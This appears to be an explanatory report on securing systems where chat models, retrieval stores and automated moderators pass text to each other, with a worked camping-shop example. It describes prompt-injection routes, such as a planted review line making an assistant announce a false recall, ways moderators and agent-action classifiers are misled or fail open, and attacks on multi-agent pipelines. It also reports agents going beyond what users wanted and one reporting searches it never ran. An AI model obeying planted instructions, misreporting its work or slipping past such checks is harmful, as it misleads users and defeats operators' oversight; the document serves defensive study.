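# Security of systems in which chatbots and automated content moderators work together

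## What these systems are and how they can fail

Many online services that let people talk to a language model also use automated moderators. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, what is likely to come next. The *chat model* is the language model that converses with a user or carries out a task for one. A *moderator* is an automated component that decides whether a message, answer, post or action may go through. Its decision, or *verdict*, is to allow the item, block it, or send it to a human. Chat models and moderators, with the tools they call and the data stores they read from, form a *chain*, in which one component's output becomes another's input. A *handoff* is a point where text or a verdict passes from one component to the next.

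Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but services add separate moderators because that training does not always work. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of the field, records the concern that the models may still produce harmful content, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a user has deliberately elicited it. A separate moderator gives the operator a second chance to stop a harmful answer, and the operator can adjust or replace the moderator without changing the chat model. Sites that publish what their users write needed moderation long before chatbots existed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta AI, notes that the line between what users write and what models write is blurring, so social networks, retailers and chatbot makers now face much the same task.

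Moderators are usually named for their position in the system. An *input filter* checks a message before the chat model reads it, and an *output filter* checks an answer before the user sees it. An *exchange classifier* judges an answer together with the conversation that produced it. The conversation matters because nobody can judge a reply such as "yes, about two spoonfuls" without the question.

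Older moderators were mostly classifiers that learned a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, and good labels are slow to get. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta needs several months to produce a few thousand reliable labels, including a couple of months to train expert reviewers after policy staff label the first few hundred examples. A language model needs fewer labels because its general training already covers a lot of wording and context. In Meta's tests, models trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) on a few hundred examples often matched models trained to copy tens of thousands of labels. Some moderators can also follow a rule written in plain prose. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes two moderators from autumn 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels content by reasoning from whatever policy the operator supplies. The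 streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard uses nine fixed categories, but it checks an answer token by token while the chat model is still writing, so a service can cut the answer off.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks on such systems, but people often confuse the terms. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, complained about this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, prompt injection needs an application that joins its developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the model's own safety filters. Security companies tend to classify attacks by how the hostile text reaches the model. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research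 arm Unit 42, and *Web LLM attacks*, PortSwigger's training material for security testers, both call it direct injection when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect injection when it comes through an outside source such as a web page or email.

Someone securing a chain can tell a jailbreak from prompt injection by who wrote the text and whom it harms. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The user writes the text and wants the result, and the harm falls on the operator or on anyone the user then turns the result against. *Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. A third party typically writes the text, and the victim may be the user whose question led the model to read it. In PortSwigger's *Lab*, a training exercise set in a practice shop, the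 victim is a customer who asks the live chat about a leather jacket. The trainee has to get the customer's account deleted by planting text for the assistant to find. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for the filters in its Azure cloud service, draws a similar line between "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks", in which third parties place instructions inside documents.

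Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted speaker. The distinction still determines which defences can work. Suspending a user's account may deter jailbreaks, but it punishes the victim when an injection came from elsewhere. An input filter that checks only the user's message misses text that arrives in a document.

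### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the data as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token from the text so far, without separating commands from data. In the post's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The CV follows in the same prompt and contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, and nothing inside the model marks which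 instruction came from the recruiter and which from the applicant.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks designers can reduce the likelihood of such attacks and the damage they do, but that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

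Developers divide a chat model's input into tagged sections for the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and they train the model to give some sections more authority than others. Ye and colleagues tested how strongly these tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag in turn and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify the surrounding tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a conversation about gardening in which every line carried the user's tag, including lines that were really the model's own reasoning. The probe rated these reasoning lines 85% reasoning and 2% user text, which showed that their style had a stronger effect than the tag.

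That is one conversation with one model, but the probe's readings also predicted behaviour in 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a chat model that acts through tools) leak data. Ye and colleagues found that the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where it measured the most. This makes role confusion a good candidate for a main cause of prompt injection, though a correlation cannot show that it is the only one.

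A moderator built from a language model has the same weakness, because its prompt has the same shape. Liu and colleagues write it as

*q* = concat(instruction; policy; content)

The model reads *q* and outputs the probability that the content violates the policy, P(*y* = 1 | *q*). The service counts the content as a violation when that probability reaches a threshold τ. The operator sets τ on test data, according to the errors it can tolerate. Since *q* contains both the instruction and the content, whoever writes the content writes part of the moderator's prompt. In Meta's example, that part includes the post under review and the account's name, bio and recent posts, all of which the account holder controls.

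Nobody has a complete remedy for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer calling the problem unsolved. He also reports a study in which persistent attackers got past 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Four kinds of moderator failure

A *miss* occurs when a moderator passes something it should block, and a *false alarm* occurs when it blocks something it should pass. Raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the moderator gives a product review a probability of 0.6, the service blocks the review with τ at 0.5 and publishes it with τ at 0.7. Publishing the review is a miss if it is abusive, and blocking it is a false alarm if it is only rude. Both errors can occur without an attacker. For example, a shop that sells drain cleaner can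 expect false alarms on ordinary questions about whether its products are poisonous.

In a *dictated verdict*, the content includes instructions telling the moderator what to decide, and the moderator complies. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported what it believes to be the first malicious attempt found in the wild to do this to an automated advertising reviewer. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text telling the reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt working on a deployed advertising reviewer, so the find is evidence that attackers are trying, but not of how often they succeed.

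When an instruction makes a moderator approve violating content, the error looks from outside like any other miss but needs a different fix. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches borderline content, but it may do nothing against an instruction that moves the estimated probability of a violation from near one to near zero. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, found that fabricated feedback from a supposed human reviewer made language-model moderators abandon correct judgments, both clearing hateful posts and condemning harmless ones.

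Sometimes the moderator gives *no usable verdict* because it is down, too slow, or returns something the waiting program cannot read. The required reply can be very specific. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, gives the model the role of a "content-safety classifier" that must check a text against 12 policies and return a single JSON object, a strict machine-readable format. If the model replies with a paragraph of advice or declines to discuss the text, the program may have no verdict to act on.

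When a moderation check fails to finish, the program that requested it can either let the content through, which is called *failing open*, or hold it back, which is called *failing closed*. Azure's filter fails open. Microsoft states that when the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code, and an error message among the filter results shows that no check took place. A program that doesn't look for that message will treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

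### A shop with an assistant and reviews

One example is an online shop that sells camping gear. Its support assistant is a chat model with an input filter and an output filter. A separate moderator reads each review that customers post, and approved reviews go into a data store, which the assistant searches when a question calls for other customers' experience. Counting the two filters, this system has three moderators and eight handoffs.

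| Handoff | From and to | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Customer to review moderator | The text of a review |
| Publication | Review moderator to review store | The verdict, and the review if the verdict is allow |
| Question | Shopper to input filter | The shopper's message |
| Admission | Input filter to assistant | The verdict, and the message if the verdict is allow |
| Search | Assistant to review store | Search words |
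| Retrieval | Review store to assistant | Approved reviews |
| Draft | Assistant to output filter | The proposed answer |
| Delivery | Output filter to shopper | The verdict, and the answer if the verdict is allow |

The shop's moderators return only "allow" or "block". A service that also refers doubtful cases to staff has two more handoffs, one to a person and one back.

A customer writes in a review that her tent stayed dry through two nights of rain but the pegs bent in stony ground. When she submits it, the review moderator receives its instruction and the shop's review policy, which forbids abuse, spam and personal details, followed by her text. The moderator returns "allow", and the shop publishes the review and adds it to its store of reviews.

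A week later, a shopper asks whether the same tent would suit a rocky campsite. The message goes to the input filter (question), which finds nothing wrong and passes it to the assistant (admission). The assistant sends a few search words to the store (search) and gets back the review and two others (retrieval). Its prompt now contains the shop's instructions, the shopper's question and text written by three strangers. The assistant writes that other customers have had pegs bend on stony ground and suggests packing stronger ones. The output filter receives this answer (draft) and allows it, and the shopper reads it (delivery).

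Every step worked as the shop intended, yet the review reached the assistant without passing through the input filter. The only moderator that read it applied a policy written for people reading a product page, and no component checked whether the review was safe for a language model to read. Commercial filters can leave a similar gap. In the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the checks covered the latest user message and, for hidden instructions, only text that the developer had marked as a document. Hostile instructions can also arrive outside reviews. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chain in which the instruction sits in an order record or a saved note. An attack can do more harm when the assistant has more powers, and PortSwigger gives the example of a support model with access to functions that manage users, orders and stock.

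An operator therefore learns little about a chain's security by counting its moderators. The shop's review moderator keeps some hostile reviews away from the assistant, but it is also one more language model that any customer can write to, and its approval becomes dangerous if the developers take "approved" to mean "safe for the assistant". A moderator can also interfere with attempts to stop an attack. Willison (2026) recounts a case in which a safety classifier overseeing an AI agent allowed a malware process to start and then blocked the command meant to stop it. An operator needs to know when each component of a chain adds protection and when it gives attackers another way in.

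## Mapping the chain: who reads what and who acts on the verdict

To find where a chain is exposed, an operator should first make a table with one row per component. Each row records what text the component reads, who can write that text, what the component outputs, who acts on the output, and who controls the component. The table below is for the camping shop, assuming the shop rents the assistant and both filters from a cloud provider and runs the review moderator on its own server.

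| Component | What it reads | Who can write that text | What it outputs | Who acts on the output | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review moderator | The shop's instruction and review policy; a review | The shop; any customer | Allow or block | The publishing program, which adds allowed reviews to the store | The shop |
| Review store | Allowed reviews; search words | Any customer; the assistant, working from a shopper's question | Matching reviews | The assistant | The shop |
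| Input filter | A filtering policy; the shopper's message | The provider and the shop; any shopper | Allow or block | The chat program, which passes the message on or refuses it | The provider, within settings the shop can change |
| Assistant | The shop's instructions; the shopper's message; retrieved reviews | The shop; any shopper; any customer with a published review | Search words; a draft answer | The review store; the output filter | The provider supplies the model, and the shop writes its instructions |
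| Output filter | A filtering policy; the draft answer | The provider and the shop; the assistant, and through it shoppers and reviewers | Allow or block | The chat program, which delivers the answer or withholds it | The provider, within settings the shop can change |

The third column takes the most work, because the component that sends a text may not be its only author. The assistant sends the output filter its answers, but it composes them from a shopper's question and other customers' reviews, so shoppers and reviewers can both influence what the filter reads. Whoever fills in the column should trace each text back to a person or a company. In the shop, a reviewer's words can reach every component except the input filter, and a shopper's question can reach every component except the review moderator. A shopper who buys a tent can also reach the moderator by writing a review.

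The fifth column shows how much depends on each verdict. If the input filter returns "allow", the chat program passes one message to the assistant, but if the review moderator does, the publishing program stores a text that the assistant may read again for months in conversations with other people. The table also shows handoffs that no moderator checks, including the retrieved reviews and the assistant's search words. The last column shows which gaps the shop can close itself and which need the provider's help.

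### Filters around a chat model

In the simplest arrangement, a moderator checks both the messages sent to a chat model and the model's answers, as in the shop. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model that labels a message or an answer "safe" or "unsafe" using a list of harm categories in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows the operator's own policy, also explains its decisions, as Neumann, Turk and colleagues note in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026).

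Operators can download both models, so they can inspect and change the policy, record every verdict and choose which handoffs to check. They still have to send the model every text that needs checking, which in the shop includes the retrieved reviews.

A cloud provider's filter can add a step to the chain that the operator did not plan. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used models on Microsoft's Azure service to judge posts from the social network Bluesky. Azure's filter intercepted up to 324 posts in a single test. When a company rents a language model as a moderator, another moderator with a different policy may therefore screen the posts first.

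Filters can also come in layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Each layer needs its own row, because the second classifier cannot catch a harmful exchange that the first fails to send on.

Filters at the same point in a chain can make very different errors. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, tested several filters on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 50% of the harmful conversations, and 98% of its flags were correct, which means about 163 misses and three false alarms. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to make decisions in this test, caught 93%, and 82% of its flags were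 correct, which means about 23 misses and 67 false alarms. Both models date from 2024, and Broadhurst and colleagues were promoting a competing system. Some of Llama Guard's misses may also reflect a disagreement over what counts as harmful, since Meta trained it on its own categories. An operator choosing between these filters still needs to know which error would do more damage at that point in the chain.

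### Moderators that approve an agent's actions

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, traditionally after asking permission. Many developers stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a moderator that decides for the developer.

Anthropic's version is the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, dates the mode's announcement to 24 March 2026. In August, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from the 14th. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

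Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of auto mode, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the agent's actions. Auto mode has two checks. The first is a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If the text looks like prompt injection, the probe adds a warning, but the text still reaches the agent. The second is a classifier that can block an action before it happens. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

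Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool output because hostile text arrives there. Suppose text on a web page causes the agent to try to send the project's passwords to an unknown site. The classifier sees only an attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the attempt. The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot always tell where the agent got a detail, such as whether it looked up or invented the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

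Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also make unchecked edits inside the project folder, where Anthropic expects developers to catch mistakes through version control. Commands that the user has approved in a narrow rule, such as one for running tests, also skip the classifier. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's configuration guide warns that such a rule can allow a destructive option that its author did not foresee. Operators can close most of this gap with a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

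An agent can also give part of its task to a second agent, which creates two more handoffs. The second agent receives the assignment as if it were a user's message, so anything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the assignment before the second agent gets it, when the classifier can still compare it with the real user's request and block it. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only adds a warning for the first agent.

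Operators can inspect and tune much of this. According to Anthropic, they can print the classifier's rules, which are in ordinary prose, and add their own. Some rules block an action unconditionally, while others allow it if the user has specifically asked for it. Operators can also list the code repositories, web domains and storage that the classifier should trust. But an operator who writes a new list of rules and leaves out the marker for the defaults deletes the built-in ones. In the strictest list, that means losing the rule against sending data out.

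According to the configuration guide, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that guides the agent. Anthropic stops the classifier from taking its settings from files in the project folder, because a downloaded repository could include its own permissions. But a project's CLAUDE.md can sit in the same folder, so anyone who can edit it can write instructions that both the agent and the classifier read.

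OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, for its agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* (dated 11 May by *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, 2026) explains that a second agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. This reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their output, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. Reading the tool output lets the reviewer trace where a job number came from, but also exposes it to text from hostile web pages. The default policy is public, and operators can edit it. A company's settings override those of individual users.

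Most of Codex's actions never reach the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it, and that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

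Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. This suggests that the user's messages, which the classifier relies on most, are the hardest for it to interpret.

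Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections across three kinds of attack, and 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering. They attribute most of the extra misses to actions the reviewer rated too minor to deny, and say researchers often agreed with those ratings. Because the companies used different test cases, nobody can rank the products by these figures.

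Whether a moderator improves on human approval depends on how carefully the human would have read the request. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may do better on their own projects. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, which supports the idea that people tire of checking.

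Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without a moderator, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against three Claude models, and 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto-review thus stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, whereas almost no attacks on the Claude models worked even without auto mode. The test used versions from July 2026, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

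### Moderators that judge posts

A platform moderator works more like the shop's review moderator, but its verdict may affect what millions of people see. Bluesky is useful to researchers because it publishes both its users' posts and its moderation labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that software from a company called Hive applies six of Bluesky's nine main labels, including those for pornography, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators apply the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Chou and colleagues studied those three labels and found that Bluesky took at least a day to apply them in more than 80% of cases, which is consistent with human moderation.

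Chou and colleagues tested whether language models could apply these three labels. They collected posts in August 2025 and gave seven models 3,306 of them, along with Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the label. Three of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and could run on a single consumer graphics card. On posts where the human judges agreed, the open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of violations and passed 91% to 100% of acceptable posts. The four proprietary models caught 72% to 98% and passed 93% to 99%.

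The models tended to be too strict about rudeness and too lenient about intolerance and threats. They caught 95% to 98% of rude posts but passed only 91% to 96% of polite ones. For intolerance and threats, they passed at least 98% of acceptable posts, but all except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b missed substantially more violations. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because Chou and colleagues left out posts on which people disagreed. They also counted a post as a violation whenever a cloud provider's filter intercepted it, so some of the proprietary models' verdicts came from the filter.

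Harmful posts are rare in an ordinary feed, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky and judged 27 of them to be unsafe. A moderator that caught 95% of violations and passed 95% of acceptable posts would flag about 26 of the unsafe posts and 49 harmless ones.

Their own experiment shows this effect. It covered 4,000 posts, many with images, in four groups: the random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives results for the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe posts that the moderator flags, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall /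 (precision + recall). The models received Bluesky's full policy except where noted in the table.

| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 (open-weight) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
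| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Bluesky's service found about three of the 27 unsafe posts and flagged nothing else. Gemini 3.5 found about 18, but also flagged about 15 harmless posts. Gemini has the better F1 score, but the choice between them depends on who acts on the verdict. If staff review every flag, about 15 false alarms are worth reviewing to find about 15 more unsafe posts. If a program removes flagged posts automatically, users lose about 15 posts that broke no rule. The sample is also so small that a single unsafe post changes recall by almost four percentage points.

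The gap in Bluesky's coverage was clearer among the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged 34.6% of these 1,000 posts unsafe, and Gemini flagged 87% of the unsafe ones. In both studies, however, the models assessed each post without the surrounding conversation or any linked page, so a platform that copied the design would leave both unchecked.

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model from which Meta made it. With its own categories, it flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations, none of which the researchers considered unsafe. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to about 4%, but it still did worse than Llama 4 in all four groups. Shieldstral, a 2026 model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts. Operators should therefore test whether a moderator follows an edited policy before they rely on such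 edits.

### Written policies as prompts

Researchers use the term *policy-as-prompt* when an operator gives a language model a written policy and asks it to judge content. The operator can change the rules by editing the document, without collecting new labels or retraining. The document can be long; Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's.

The researchers gave the models different parts of Bluesky's policy to see which helped. With short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so they used Hive's rules for the labels that Hive applies.

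A platform that uses policy-as-prompt still has to find out how a model interprets the policy document. When asked to cite the rules behind its decisions, Gemma 4 never mentioned half of the 177 rules. A model's citations are weak evidence of what influenced it, but they give the operator a starting point for investigation. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about a post, they cited noticeably different rules, and two of the researchers often could not agree on which model was right.

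*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change the verdict on the same content. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same as the policy became more detailed. Even so, changing 4% of decisions affects 40 posts in every thousand, more than the number of unsafe posts in their random sample. Anyone who can edit the policy therefore belongs in the moderator's row, and edits need testing like any other software change.

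Neumann and colleagues argue that a platform's policy does not fully control the model that reads it. Model developers train their systems to put the developer's instructions above those of their customers, so a platform's rules rank below the developer's. They also worry that communities will lose the people who know how to interpret their rules, and conclude that language models should only assist human decisions. Neumann and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment. Chou and colleagues' results don't refute it, because agreement with human labels doesn't show who answers for a mistake or hears an appeal.

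Some moderators use past decisions as well as written rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten typical examples of each label instead of the detailed policy, and Gemini's F1 on random posts was almost the same, at 0.59. But Gemma 4 slowed from about 49 posts a minute to ten, and labelling the whole test set with GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. *Case as Judge* proposes a cheaper method that labels a new post by a vote among similar stored cases, so no language model makes the final decision. The operator changes the policy by relabelling the cases. Past decisions add another author to the map, because users wrote the posts that now serve as examples.

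A moderator can also return a confidence score, which lets the operator send doubtful cases to a person. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read written rules and past cases but return a choice with a probability instead of free text. Jev's confidence helped identify its errors in several tests, although its stated probabilities were not always accurate. Laya's confidence was less useful. Before relying on these scores, an operator should check them against cases with known answers, because the reviewer won't see harmful content that the moderator approves with high confidence.

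### Adverts and code

An advertising moderator may read the page an advert links to as well as the advert itself. The advertiser writes both, so the hidden instructions that Unit 42 found could have reached a moderator this way. The map should also record when the moderator reads the page, since the advertiser may be able to change the page after approval.

Automated code reviewers can have much greater powers. OpenAI uses one, trained with its Codex models of late 2025, to automatically review every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, so contributors, who write what it reads, may also influence what it runs. OpenAI accepted a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a reviewer that interrupts them too often.

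Operators can tune the public version by editing AGENTS.md, a guidance file in the repository, so anyone who can edit that file can change what the reviewer looks for. OpenAI's undated guide *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that a developer can reply to a finding by asking Codex to fix it. This starts a new task with the pull request as its context, and Codex can add its fix to the code if it has permission. A contributor's text can thus pass from the reviewer to an agent that can change the code.

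## Following an attack from one component to the next

An operator can also use the map in the previous section to work out how far a hostile text could travel. The operator starts at a component that outsiders can write to and asks what that component would output if it passed the text on or obeyed it. That output is the next component's input, so the operator repeats the question there until the text reaches a person, triggers an action or goes no further. The map covers only text, but *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also undermine a moderator through ordinary software flaws and hardware faults.

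In the camping shop, a rival could post a review that reads like a normal complaint but includes a line telling any AI assistant to say that the manufacturer has recalled the tent. The table traces that line from one component to the next.

| Handoff | What passes | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The review, including the instruction | The review policy forbids abuse, spam and personal details, and the review contains none of them |
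| Publication | The verdict "allow" and the review | The publishing program acts on the verdict without checking the text |
| Question and admission | A shopper's question about the tent | The question is harmless, and the input filter never reads reviews |
| Search and retrieval | The hostile review and two others | No moderator checks retrieved reviews |
| Draft | An answer announcing a recall | The output filter looks for harmful content and has no means of checking the claim |
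| Delivery | The same answer | The shopper has no reason to doubt the shop |

All three moderators returned a defensible verdict on the text they received, so the shop could test each one separately and never find the gap at retrieval. The assistant may ignore the instruction, so the shop can't tell from the trace how often the attack would work and would have to test it to find out.

Hostile text can spread through a chain of components in four ways. A component may pass it on, a later component may rely on an earlier one's approval, a data store may keep it for later readers, or the text may cause its readers to copy it.

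### Relayed text

A component relays hostile text when its output carries the text or its effect to the next component. The shop's assistant does this when it announces the recall. Because the assistant writes in the shop's usual style, it may not keep the reviewer's wording, and an output filter that searches for suspicious instructions will then find none. If the assistant does keep the wording, that wording may include an instruction aimed at the output filter.

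Text can also gain authority when one agent relays it to another. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that resisted a malicious instruction carried it out when it came from another agent. The shop would face this problem if it added a refund agent that takes requests from the assistant. The refund agent might refuse a shopper who asks for a refund without returning the tent, but accept the same request from the assistant because it looks like the shop's own decision. Unless the shop limits what the assistant can authorise, anyone who can influence the assistant can also influence refunds.

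On the map, the people who can write to the refund agent would therefore include every customer who has published a review.

### Approvals that prove too little

A developer who skips the check at retrieval because every stored review has passed moderation is assuming that the moderator judged whether the reviews were safe to pass to the assistant, which it was not asked to do. The assistant may make the same mistake if its instructions describe the reviews as approved.

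An approval applies to one text, under one policy, at one time. If the shop lets customers edit their reviews after publication, the old verdict does not apply to the edited text. If the shop bans instructions to AI assistants in June, the reviews it approved in May were never checked against that rule. The shop can avoid misapplying a verdict by storing it with the policy's version, the purpose of the check and a digital fingerprint of the exact text. The program that retrieves reviews can then reject any text whose fingerprint has changed, or which no moderator has checked for use by a language model.

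An attacker can also fake an approval. A review might end with a note claiming that the shop's safety team has verified it, and the assistant would receive the note in the same stream of text as the shop's real instructions. An ordinary program avoids this confusion if it takes verdicts only from the moderator's own records.

### Missing checks or weak models

Bappy and colleagues tested both relayed text and invented approvals as attacks. They conclude that success depends on whether there are checks between agents, and that the choice of model makes little difference. If they are right, an operator should spend money on those checks before paying for a more resistant chat model.

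Bappy and colleagues started with 147 recorded runs of AI agents on benchmark tasks, in which nobody was attacking the agents and people had marked 836 errors. They judged that 452 of these errors had spread beyond the step where they began and were of a kind an attacker could cause deliberately. In one run, an agent reported search results without having searched, and they counted this as evidence of vulnerability to prompt injection. The error shows an unsupported claim entering a chain, but not that the agent would obey an outsider's instruction.

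The experiment used a pipeline of ten agents. A coordinator and a planner divide up each task, and two researchers, an analyst and a coder carry it out. A reviewer and a critic check the work, a summariser writes the answer, and a validator checks the answer. The experiment ran this pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, and tested four kinds of attack, each in three versions of increasing strength.

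| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in retrieved text | The text crosses at least two handoffs without any agent flagging it | 61–72% |
| False plans and false verdicts from the reviewer or critic | The coordinator accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is finished | The agents' compliance with the plan falls below half | 81–86% |
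| An impostor in place of a real agent | Later agents accept its output and pass it on | 76–78% |

The pipeline was 80% accurate without an attack, and every attack reduced its accuracy. Planted instructions and false verdicts crossed four to six handoffs. The pipeline rarely recovered once an attack had succeeded. Its best recovery rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 against impostors, and no model reached 10% against planted instructions or false completion signals.

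Bappy and colleagues argue that the model matters little because success rates differ by at most 7 percentage points between models but by 25 between attacks. However, their own range for planted instructions, 61% to 72%, is a gap of 11 points between models. The gap between attacks is also hard to interpret because each attack has its own definition of success. For one, success means that a text crosses two handoffs, and for another, that a team of agents abandons its plan, so the difference between their rates does not measure how much the pipeline's design matters.

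A more basic problem is that all the runs used the same pipeline. Showing that missing checks decide the outcome would require running it with and without them, and Bappy and colleagues never added the checks they recommend. They support their claim with a formula instead:

*S* = Pr[*B*(*m*, *e*) = 0]

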